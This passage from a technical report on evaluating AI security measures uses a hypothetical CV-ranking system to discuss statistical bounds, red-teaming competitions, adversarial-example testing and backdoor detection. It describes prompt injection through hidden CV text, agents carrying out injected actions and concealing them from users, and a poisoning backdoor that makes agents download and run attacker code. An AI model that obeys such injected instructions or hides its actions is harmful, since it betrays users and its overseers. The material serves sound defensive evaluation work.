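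Finally, the company needs to measure how much the scanner disrupts normal use. A scanner that deleted all the text in every CV would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but it would also make the software useless.

### What a run without successes supports

Suppose the company runs *n* trials with the scanner on and no attack succeeds. The true success rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because the company may have been lucky. Each trial fails with probability 1 − *p*, so if the trials are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The company can look for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

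(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A true rate above this bound would make a clean run even less likely, so the company can report with 95% confidence that the rate is below it. The 95% means that the method gives too low a bound in at most 5% of test runs, not that this scanner has a 95% chance of being good enough.

| Trials, all without a success | Upper bound on the success rate |
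|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

At 95% confidence, it takes 299 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%. When there are no failures in *n* trials and *n* is more than a few dozen, 3 divided by *n* is a good approximation of the upper bound on the failure rate.

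The error bars that most AI developers use don't work here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the standard formula gives an error of exactly zero when every result is the same, however many trials there were. The formula is also too optimistic for small tests with mixed results. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a Bayesian one. The formula above is the one-sided version of a third method, the exact interval, which the paper considers somewhat too cautious. For a clean run, the difference is tiny. To support "below 1%", a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely needs 298 trials instead of 299. It matters more whether the bound is one-sided. A two-sided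 exact interval also allows for error at the lower end and needs 368 clean trials, so a standard should specify which one it means.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's later model Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios for agents that use a web browser. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%, which is a good result but doesn't support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

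The company has to fix the number of trials in advance. If the true success rate of attacks is exactly 1%, a run of 299 trials has a 5% chance of containing no successful attacks. If the company repeated that run ten times and reported only the best one, the chance of reporting no successful attacks would rise to 40%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the company needs 473 trials in total if one attack succeeds and 628 if two succeed, but it can't keep extending the test until it gets the result it wants.

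Good systems also often fail short tests. A scanner with a true rate of 0.5% meets the 1% threshold, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a success. With 1,000 trials, the company could allow up to four successes, and the scanner's chance of passing would rise to about 44%. A provider with a good measure therefore has a reason to pay for more trials.

For fake training records, running this many trials quickly becomes impractical, because each one may require retraining the model. If retraining takes four hours, 299 trials take about 50 days. Measuring how many places each application moves would make more sense, since the size of an effect gives more information than a yes-or-no result.

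### Repeated attempts

A threshold of 1% per attempt can be too lenient because attackers can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 98% chance within 392, the number of attempts in the jailbreaking study.

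To keep the chance below 1% over 100 attempts, the company would need a rate of about 0.01% per attempt, and nearly 30,000 clean trials to support it. Counting each series of 100 attempts as one trial doesn't save any work, because the company would need 299 clean series, or 29,900 attempts. Limiting the number of attempts takes much less work. The company could, for instance, accept one CV per person for each vacancy and not show applicants their rank. It would then have to check that applicants can't get round the limit with a second email address.

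In practice, attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on an older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Given the 4.7% rate, the formula for independent attempts predicts 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. In the NIST experiment, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts, whereas the formula predicts almost 100%. The likely reason is that attacks on some targets succeed almost every time and attacks on others almost never do, so repeating an attack on a hard target achieves little. If attackers learned from each failure, however, the formula would underestimate the danger. Testers should therefore measure repeated attempts instead of calculating their success rate from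 a single one.

Few developers published such figures in the first half of 2026. VentureBeat compared safety documents from four large developers and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rise with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for attacks through connected services, and Google published no results for prompt injection.

### Similar test cases

The 299 trials also have to be independent, which is difficult to achieve when one person writes them all. Suppose a tester writes ten hidden instructions and makes 30 versions of each by changing names and job titles. This gives 300 trials, but if the scanner recognises one version of an instruction, it will probably recognise the others. Statisticians measure this similarity as a correlation between 0 (the versions' results are unrelated) and 1 (they are always the same).

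With *m* versions of each template and a correlation of *r* between their results, the effective number of independent trials is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For 30 versions and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 300 trials are equivalent to only about 44 independent ones. If none of the attacks succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 6.6%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give.

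Adding more versions of each template would hardly help. With ten templates and this correlation, even a million trials would give no more information than 50 independent ones. A hundred templates with three versions each would be equivalent to about 214 independent trials, which lowers the bound to 1.4%. Inventing new attacks is therefore a better use of the tester's time than varying old ones.

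*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language model evaluations, reports that in real tests, error estimates that allow for repeated sampling of the same question can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. In the example with ten templates, the factor would be about 2.6.

After a clean run, however, the correlation can't be calculated because every result is the same. The usual correction for clustered questions also gives an error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues compared several methods on simulated clusters, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was reliable at every sample size. The hiring company could estimate the correlation from the trials with the scanner switched off, where enough attacks succeed to show whether the successes cluster by template. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the scanner's failures may cluster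 differently from those of the model behind it.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, describes a report that distinguishes between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is harder to estimate, and some AI models differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. For the scanner, the fixed set is the ten templates, but the assessor wants to know how it handles hidden instructions in general. The statistical models that NIST recommends also separate variation between questions from variation between a model's repeated answers to the same question. A tester can use this to decide whether to write new attacks or repeat the existing ones.

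### False alarms

Suppose the scanner detects 95% of CVs with hidden instructions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one CV in 10,000 contains an attack. Among a million CVs, the results would be:

| | CVs with an attack | Honest CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, fewer than one in a hundred. Honest CVs are so much more common than attacks that false alarms on 1% of them far outnumber the attacks the scanner catches. If one CV in a hundred contained an attack, about half of the same scanner's alarms would be real.

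Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the software rejects every flagged CV, the company turns away 9,999 honest applicants to stop 95 cheats. If it deletes the hidden text and ranks the CV on what remains, a false alarm does little harm. Recruiters could instead check the flagged CVs, but people who find one real case in a hundred soon stop looking carefully.

For half of the alarms to be real at the original rate of attack, the scanner could flag only about one honest CV in 10,500. By the same formula used for clean runs, the company would need to scan 29,956 honest CVs without an alarm to support a claim that the false alarm rate is below 0.01%, though honest CVs are easy to collect. The company should also check whether the false alarms fall mainly on one group, such as applicants who use unusual document templates or write in a second language. The rate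 for that group could be 10% even if the average is 1%.

Developers make this trade-off deliberately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms. A threshold for successful attacks should therefore come with one for false alarms, and the provider should meet both at the same setting. Otherwise, the provider could report the attack success rate from a strict setting and the false alarm rate from a lenient one.

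### An opponent who chooses

All these bounds assume that future attacks will be drawn at random from the same pool as the test attacks. A factory can test 299 light bulbs and draw conclusions about the rest of the batch because nobody is searching the batch for a defective one, but attackers search for inputs that get past the scanner. Suppose one hidden instruction in 10,000 gets past it every time. A random sample of 299 would miss that instruction 97% of the time, and the claim "below 1%" would still be true. But an applicant who found the instruction could post it online, and it would work for everyone who copied it.

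When NIST staff and British colleagues developed attacks for the model under test, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that agents process. It cautions that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

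In June 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) discussed a case in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed. The formula would give an upper bound of 0.05%. Willison still saw no guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail, and advised against using such systems where an attack could do irreversible damage. His view is compatible with the bound, which covers only attackers like those who tried. A provider should therefore state which attackers the bound covers, for example "below 1% for attacks by two experienced testers who had a week and a copy of the scanner".

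### Who decides how much risk may remain

The company can base its threshold on how much harm it would accept. If it handles a million applications a year and 100 contain hidden instructions, an attack success rate of 1% means that about one applicant a year gains an unfair advantage, perhaps taking an interview from someone else. If 10,000 applicants try the trick, the same rate produces 100 cases. To allow no more than ten, the company would need a threshold of 0.1%, and ten times as many trials to test it. The calculation depends on a guess about how many people will cheat, but it shows the assessor how much harm the company is prepared to accept.

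A threshold can also be based on the state of the art. If comparable products let through 0.5% of the same attacks, a company whose product lets through 1% should explain why. Such a threshold can quickly become outdated. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. The threshold can also be too lenient if every product on the market is weak.

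The company could also compare the software with whatever it replaces. White text doesn't fool a recruiter who reads a printed CV, so for this attack the comparison gives a very strict threshold. The software might do better against tricks that do fool recruiters, such as invented job titles. Even at the same error rate, though, the software can be riskier, because recruiters make different mistakes from one another, while a trick that works on the software works against every employer who uses it.

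The Act sets no figure, so lawyers have to work out how far "appropriate" obliges a provider to go. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as allowing an acceptable remaining risk, and add that providers must balance all its requirements while reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann reads the risk management rules through the safety engineering principle "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a provider to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate.

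These readings can lead to different results. Suppose the hiring company has reached 1%, which everyone agrees is tolerable, and could reach 0.1% for another €20,000 a year. If the risk only has to be acceptable, the company can stop there. Under Teichmann's reading, it has to spend the money unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit for applicants. The Act also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", which, taken literally, would not let them consider cost. Teichmann's reading seems the most workable of the three because it requires cheap improvements without demanding unlimited spending, although someone still has to put a value on a lost interview.

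Teichmann notes that the Act gives no numerical thresholds for harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Developers make the first choices, while standards bodies and regulators work out metrics and acceptable levels over time. Teichmann stresses that weighing benefits against people's rights takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis. This is a good reason not to leave the threshold to engineers, whether they work for the provider or sit on a standards committee.

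It would be sensible to divide the decision among a standards committee, public authorities and the provider. The committee could fix the parts that don't depend on the product, such as the confidence level, the treatment of similar test cases and the duty to report repeated attempts. These would fit naturally in acceptance criteria like those in clause 11.9 of prEN 18282. For the most serious harms, public authorities could set a limit that no provider may exceed. Within that limit, the provider would propose and justify its own figure.

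Some thresholds will be too strict to test. If the harm is severe enough to require an attack success rate below one in a million, the company would need about three million trials with no successful attack, and even those would cover only the attacks its testers had thought of. The company should then limit what a successful attack can do, for example by having a recruiter read every application before anyone is turned down.

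## Testing resistance to inputs built to mislead the model

Attackers search for a single input that defeats the measure, so the assessor has to search for one too. If the assessor finds none, either the measure is strong or the search was weak, and the assessor can't tell which from the test result alone.

Suppose the hiring company adds a model that sorts scans of professional certificates into genuine and forged. An applicant with a forged certificate could keep making small changes to the scan, too slight for a recruiter to notice, until the model accepts it. To test for this, the company first defines an allowed set for each scan, which contains all the altered versions that the model should still label correctly. If *x* is a scan, *y* its correct label, *S*(*x*) its allowed set and *f* the model, then:

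robust accuracy = share of test scans for which *f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ in *S*(*x*)

A single wrong label in the set counts as a failure, so testers search for the worst input. A scan of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. If each value may move by up to 8 steps either way, the set contains about 17^150,528 versions. Nobody can try them all, so testers use search programs, which may miss a misleading input that a better program would find. The robust accuracy they measure can therefore be too high but not too low. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, whereas one successful attack is enough to show that the defence fails.

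### The allowed set, the tester's knowledge and the effort

Researchers usually define the allowed set by one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it permits a large change in a few places or a tiny change everywhere. A model that resists one kind of change may not resist the other. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten models when attackers may use several kinds of change. If the company tests only the kind of change it trained the model to resist, the result will overstate the model's resistance.

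The tester's knowledge also matters. In a white-box test, the tester can see the model's weights and the defence, while in a black-box test they can only submit inputs and see the answers. Applicants would normally have only black-box access. A white-box test is still worth doing, because a tester who can see the weights can do everything an outsider can, usually much faster. Weights can also leak, so a standard shouldn't accept a measure that relies on their secrecy unless the provider also protects them.

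Searching harder for misleading inputs can lower a model's measured robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for the same image classifiers under PGD100, a single search method, and AutoAttack, a collection of four. For eleven of these models, robust accuracy was 2.3 to 6 percentage points lower under AutoAttack. The choice of method also changed the order of two models. The first scored 48.4% and the second 46.0% under PGD100, but under AutoAttack the first scored 42.4% and the second 43.1%. The AutoAttack difference is only seven of the 1,000 test images, so it would be rash to call either model better.

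### Defences that passed their developers' tests

Image classification has the longest record of outsiders retesting published defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers had claimed that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven owed their good results to obfuscated gradients. Most programs that search for misleading inputs use the model's gradient, a calculation of how its error responds to small changes in the input. The seven defences made the gradient useless to these programs, which then missed misleading inputs that still existed. Athalye and colleagues adapted their searches to each defence and overcame six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%, and one partially, reducing it to 55%. One of the other two defences, which trains the model on misleading examples, kept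 47% accuracy under attack, and the retest did not contradict its developers' claims.

They also list warning signs that a search isn't working, which an assessor can check without inventing a new attack:

- Random guessing finds misleading inputs that the search program missed.
- A tester without access to the model does better than one with access.
- A search that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
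- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.
- Even with unlimited changes, some attacks fail.

The last sign is the easiest to understand. With unlimited changes, the tester could replace the forged certificate with a picture of a genuine one, so a working search should always succeed. If the hiring company's tester reports 80% success under these conditions, the 20% of attempts that failed must be due to a fault in the search.

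Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a test was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise inside the model and concluded that the five signs do not cover every case. An assessor therefore can't accept a test just because it shows none of the signs, although any one of them is a reason to reject it. Automated checks have the same limitation, though the one in *Auto-ART* recognised 11 of 12 setups known to hide gradients.

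By 2020, nearly all developers of defences against misleading inputs were testing them with adaptive attacks, which testers design with knowledge of the defence. Almost none had done so in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) overcame all thirteen recent defences they chose from three leading conferences, even though the developers had tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period would have failed. But they say they dropped none of their original choices, and the developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked.

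Tramèr and colleagues argue that the tools for a proper test already existed and that the failures came from how developers used them. Many had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The hiring company could make the same mistake in good faith by downloading a well-known "adaptive" attack, running it against its certificate model and reporting that the model passed. An assessor should ask who designed the attack for this measure, what they thought the measure's weakest point was and which attempts failed. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier papers left out such details and described only the final attack.

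*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that researchers have used adaptive attacks to overcome more than 50 defences from leading conferences. It predicts that they will overcome language-model defences less often, because testing these costs more and fewer outsiders can afford it. If so, a lack of published successful attacks is weaker evidence of security for a language-model filter than for an image classifier.

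### What the standard benchmarks show

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, runs AutoAttack on every model so that the results are comparable. It restricts which models it accepts because some defences tend to make a standard search give misleading results. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 of the leaderboard's models trained to resist misleading inputs. The leaderboard uses small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) or a hundred (CIFAR-100), and larger photographs in a thousand categories (ImageNet). The last column compares each model's accuracy on unaltered images with that of an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

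| Images and allowed change | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8 steps per colour value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8 steps per colour value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, up to 4 steps per colour value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

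The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly but only 75.28% under attack, even after years of work on a problem with ten categories and a precisely defined attacker. It mislabels 6.4% of unaltered images, about thirteen times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary model. Part of that difference comes from comparing different designs, and Nolte and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether robustness has to reduce accuracy. But a provider that reports robust accuracy should also report the loss of ordinary accuracy, since honest applicants are harmed when the certificate model rejects genuine scans.

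A benchmark can help establish the state of the art. If the best published methods reach 75% on an easy task, the hiring company needs unusually strong evidence to credibly claim 99% for a similar allowed set. Even so, 75% may not be good enough for deciding whether someone's qualifications are genuine, so the company may have to use the model only to choose which certificates a person should check.

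Programs that search for misleading inputs need testing too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that a flawed tool can invalidate any certification that depends on it. It presents AttackBench, which ranks attack implementations on a public leaderboard. An assessor could use the ranking to reject a provider's result if the provider tested with a weak implementation.

### Certified robustness

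For some allowed sets, mathematics can replace the search. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. The company makes many copies of a scan and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The certificate model labels every copy, and the most common label is the smoothed model's answer. A slight change to the original scan barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote counts by much.

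Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the vote can withstand. If the most common label has a probability of at least *p*A among the noisy copies and every other label has a probability of at most *p*B, the answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 distance below:

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

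Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. Suppose the company scales colour values from 0 to 1 and sets σ to 0.5, and the model labels 90% of the noisy copies "forged" and 10% "genuine". Then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. No attacker can change the answer with an alteration shorter than 0.64, whatever their skill or knowledge of the model.

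That distance allows only tiny changes when they are spread across a whole image. An attacker can move a single colour value by up to 163 of the 255 steps if they change nothing else. If they change all 150,528 values equally, each can move by only 0.42 of a step, which is less than an ordinary image file can record. RobustBench's ImageNet test allows a change of up to 4 steps in every value, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, nearly ten times the certified radius. The proof doesn't cover a change that large, though the certificate model might still give the right answer.

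The company can't calculate the probabilities exactly, so it estimates them from a sample of noisy copies, and the guarantee holds only at a stated confidence level. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, *p*A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and with σ still at 0.5 the radius is about 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius rises only to about 1.9. More noise would increase the radius for the same label counts, but the copies would be harder for the model to label.

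Certification also guarantees only that the answer won't change, so a wrong answer can be certified as easily as a right one. Cohen and colleagues therefore count only correct answers when they report a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes with an ℓ2 distance below 0.5. Normally distributed noise of equal strength everywhere certifies only allowed sets of this shape. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other kinds of noise that certify other shapes. A recruiter might notice nothing odd if the certificate were rotated or had a different seal pasted onto it, but either change can alter thousands of pixels by a large amount, which puts the image far outside the radius.

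An assessor should give a robustness certificate more weight than any failed search for misleading inputs, but only for the set of inputs the certificate covers. If attackers have no reason to stay within that set, the company still has to test inputs outside it.

### Language models and agents

Researchers have not agreed on a limit for changes to text like the limit on pixel changes used for images. An applicant can hide anything from one line to three pages of text in a CV, in any language, and it makes little sense to measure how far the result is from an honest CV. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that attacks on language models are therefore harder to define, defend against and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. Human testers were also still better than automated searches at finding the worst inputs, so a tester can't just run a stronger program.

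Prompt injection is arguably easier to test than other attacks on language models in one respect. Testers can check whether an agent sent an email to a stranger, while people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. But the test needs a realistic environment with working tools, which is expensive to build.

NIST tested agent hijacking with AgentDojo, an open framework that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a messaging service and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across data that contains instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks much better than the previous version, so a developer that tested only those attacks could have reported a clear improvement.

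The success rate rose from 11% to 81% when NIST's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute designed attacks for this model. The testers developed their attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and measured the rate on workspace tasks they had set aside. This makes the result more convincing, because they couldn't tailor an attack to the tasks used for the measurement. The attacks also worked in the other three environments. Before the tests, NIST's staff spent several days improving the framework, including repairing faults in its standard scenarios, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a public test works correctly as downloaded.

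*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger test, a public competition that Gray Swan organised in late 2025 with the British and American institutes and several developers. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause, but controlled only one piece of outside data, such as an email. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced both models, so the figures are more useful for judging the method than for choosing a product.

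Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios. The hiring company might call such a model safe based on the rate per attempt, but an attacker interested in one particular scenario cares whether any attempt can succeed there. Successes also kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace for every model, so there was no sign that the participants had run out of attacks.

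The measured success rate also depended on what counted as a successful attack. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer concealed this from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. The company should probably also count attacks that a recruiter might notice, because recruiters who handle hundreds of applications won't read every explanation.

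NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that evaluations have to keep changing because real attackers adapt to each target. The organisers have acted on this. Reflection, a developer taking part in a related challenge, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Old attacks can be a poor substitute for new ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, the attacks that had worked on one of the weaker models never worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

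In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission tested AI agents in English and eight other languages. When the user's task was harmless but the data contained a malicious instruction, the agent failed if it carried out even part of that instruction. It also failed if it refused the user's task, so a provider can't pass by making its system refuse everything.

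### What the criterion has to fix

To rule out an easy test, the hiring company's criterion for hidden text in CVs would have to settle at least six points, for which these are invented examples:

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| The attacker's aim | Lifting an application by more than three places, with a separate and stricter limit for revealing another applicant's details |
| Knowledge | The tester has a full description of the scanner and can see its decisions, but not the ranking model's weights |
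| Access | The tester controls one CV per vacancy and any web page that the software opens from it |
| Effort | Two experienced testers work for ten days and make at least 2,000 attempts, all of which they record |
| Fresh test cases | The testers write new attacks after the company has fixed the version under test, and count results only on vacancies they did not use for practice |
| Effect on the whole system | The testers measure the final list that the recruiter sees, and check that honest CVs keep their places |

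By design, the testers here know more than most applicants would. This partly makes up for their having only ten days, while thousands of applicants will have months. Their access should stay realistic, since giving them control of the whole database would test a different measure. The company could express the effort in attack-potential points instead of days, provided that the rating table suits AI systems.

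Testing the whole system can produce a better or worse result for the provider than testing the scanner alone. An instruction may get past the scanner and still have no effect because the ranking model ignores it. Or the scanner may do well on its own, but the software also reads a linked portfolio page that the scanner doesn't check. TechRepublic's figures for GPT-5.6 show far more successful attacks through outside material than through direct prompts, so outside material probably deserves most of the testers' time.

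### Whether two laboratories can repeat the test

Adaptive testing is hard to reconcile with the demand for objective criteria. According to RobustBench's website, adaptive evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition", and Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate them. The same software could therefore fail at a laboratory with a brilliant tester and pass at one without, and providers would soon learn to choose the laboratory where it passes. The competition partly supports this worry, since a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Rando and colleagues add that developers often update their systems without notice, so a second laboratory may not be testing the same system.

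A simple remedy for the last problem is to give both laboratories the same fixed version. The institutes in the joint exercise also fixed the test environment. Some of their source material used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so the tools' answers varied from run to run. The testers wrote fixed tools by hand instead. They also shared tasks and instructions for judging the results. These steps make known test cases repeatable, but they don't ensure that two laboratories would invent equally good new ones.

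A failure is much easier to repeat than a pass. Once a tester has found a CV that defeats the scanner, another laboratory can submit the same CV, though it may need several tries because language models don't always respond in the same way. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many didn't work again, but at least half did on the more robust models. A standard could require the tester to run each successful attack, say, twenty times and record how often it works. Two laboratories could then agree on a failure even if only one of them had found the attack.

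When laboratories check whether a security measure passes, they can use different attacks and still measure the same thing, as long as the criterion fixes the aim, the attacker's knowledge and the other conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates with survival rates in medical trials. Two hospitals treat different patients, but their results are comparable only if both measure survival over the same period, such as three years, under the same treatment. The laboratories' results will still differ somewhat, and repeated tests would show by how much.

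RobustBench uses standard and adaptive tests to complement each other. It runs AutoAttack on every model, lets outsiders submit stronger attacks, and is meant to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found. A European standard could similarly require every laboratory to run a fixed set of attacks in the same way as a minimum, then test adaptively for a set time. The fixed tests would be fully repeatable but easy to prepare for, so passing them alone shouldn't be enough.

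Laboratories still differ in skill, but the difference can be measured. In other fields, laboratories regularly receive identical samples with known contents to check their work. Standards bodies could similarly send each laboratory the same few AI systems with known weaknesses and count how many of the weaknesses it finds within the set time. A laboratory that misses most of them shouldn't issue passes. If every pass also states who did the testing and how long they spent, a market surveillance authority can tell when a stronger test is worth ordering.

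## Testing protection against poisoned data and leaked information

Testers can look for misleading inputs by attacking the finished model, but this can miss damage done by poisoned training data. An attacker can use such data to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour only when an input contains a particular trigger. The training firm's fake hiring records plant a backdoor triggered by the firm's certificate, and the ranking model treats applications without the certificate normally.

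### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose the hiring company tests its model on 10,000 past applications, five of which mention the certificate. If the model misclassifies all five, its error rate rises by at most 0.05 percentage points, which could easily be less than the difference in error rate between two training runs on clean data.

The fake records could also make the model worse at ranking everyone else, but this effect is tiny when there are few fake records. Seddik and Seddik (2026) prove this in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* for a very simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. The poison makes the model slightly more likely to misjudge one class and slightly less likely to misjudge the other, and these changes nearly cancel out. The remaining effect shrinks with the square of the share of poisoned records, so halving that share cuts the effect to about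 a quarter.

Language models can also hide a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on web text with added documents, which falsely stated that a certain command should be run when a file path contains the word "anthropic". The command downloads a program from the attacker's website and runs it. These documents made up 0.1% of the text. Several stages of clean training then turned the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

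On standard benchmarks, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, and a clean model of the same size scored 58.3%. At the end of training, the poisoned models never produced the command in response to 300 ordinary requests, but the largest ones produced it about half the time when a request contained a trigger path. By the formula for clean runs, the 300 requests support a failure rate below 1% only for requests without the trigger.

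### Why a failed search proves little

Testing every phrase that might trigger a backdoor is impractical. If the trigger consists of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a thousand per second would need about 4,000 years. Malware scanners don't solve this problem, because they look for harmful code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the harmful instruction in a backdoored model is something the model has learned, so it is in the weights.

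Some scanners look for indirect signs of a backdoor. One of them, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, has a suspect model generate text freely, on the assumption that the model has memorised the trigger and will repeat it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this idea on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, not a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

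The largest body of evidence on such scanners comes from TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence agencies. Its testers trained models with and without backdoors and kept them secret from the competing teams whose detectors they tested. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a round with language models in which the best detectors of four teams perfectly distinguished the models with backdoors from those without. Every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers ran the same detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was roughly as good as guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had been only slightly harder to detect.

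An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the middle-sized models produced the command in 11% of individual attempts, but for 52% of requests they produced it at least once in 32 attempts.

Scanners can also raise false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a statistic, calculated from a model's weights, that flagged every backdoor tested but also flagged two clean models that had learned at a quarter of the usual speed. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to training settings. If the hiring company relies on a scanner, an assessor should therefore test it blind on a mix of clean and backdoored models trained with the company's own settings.

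### How few poisoned documents are enough

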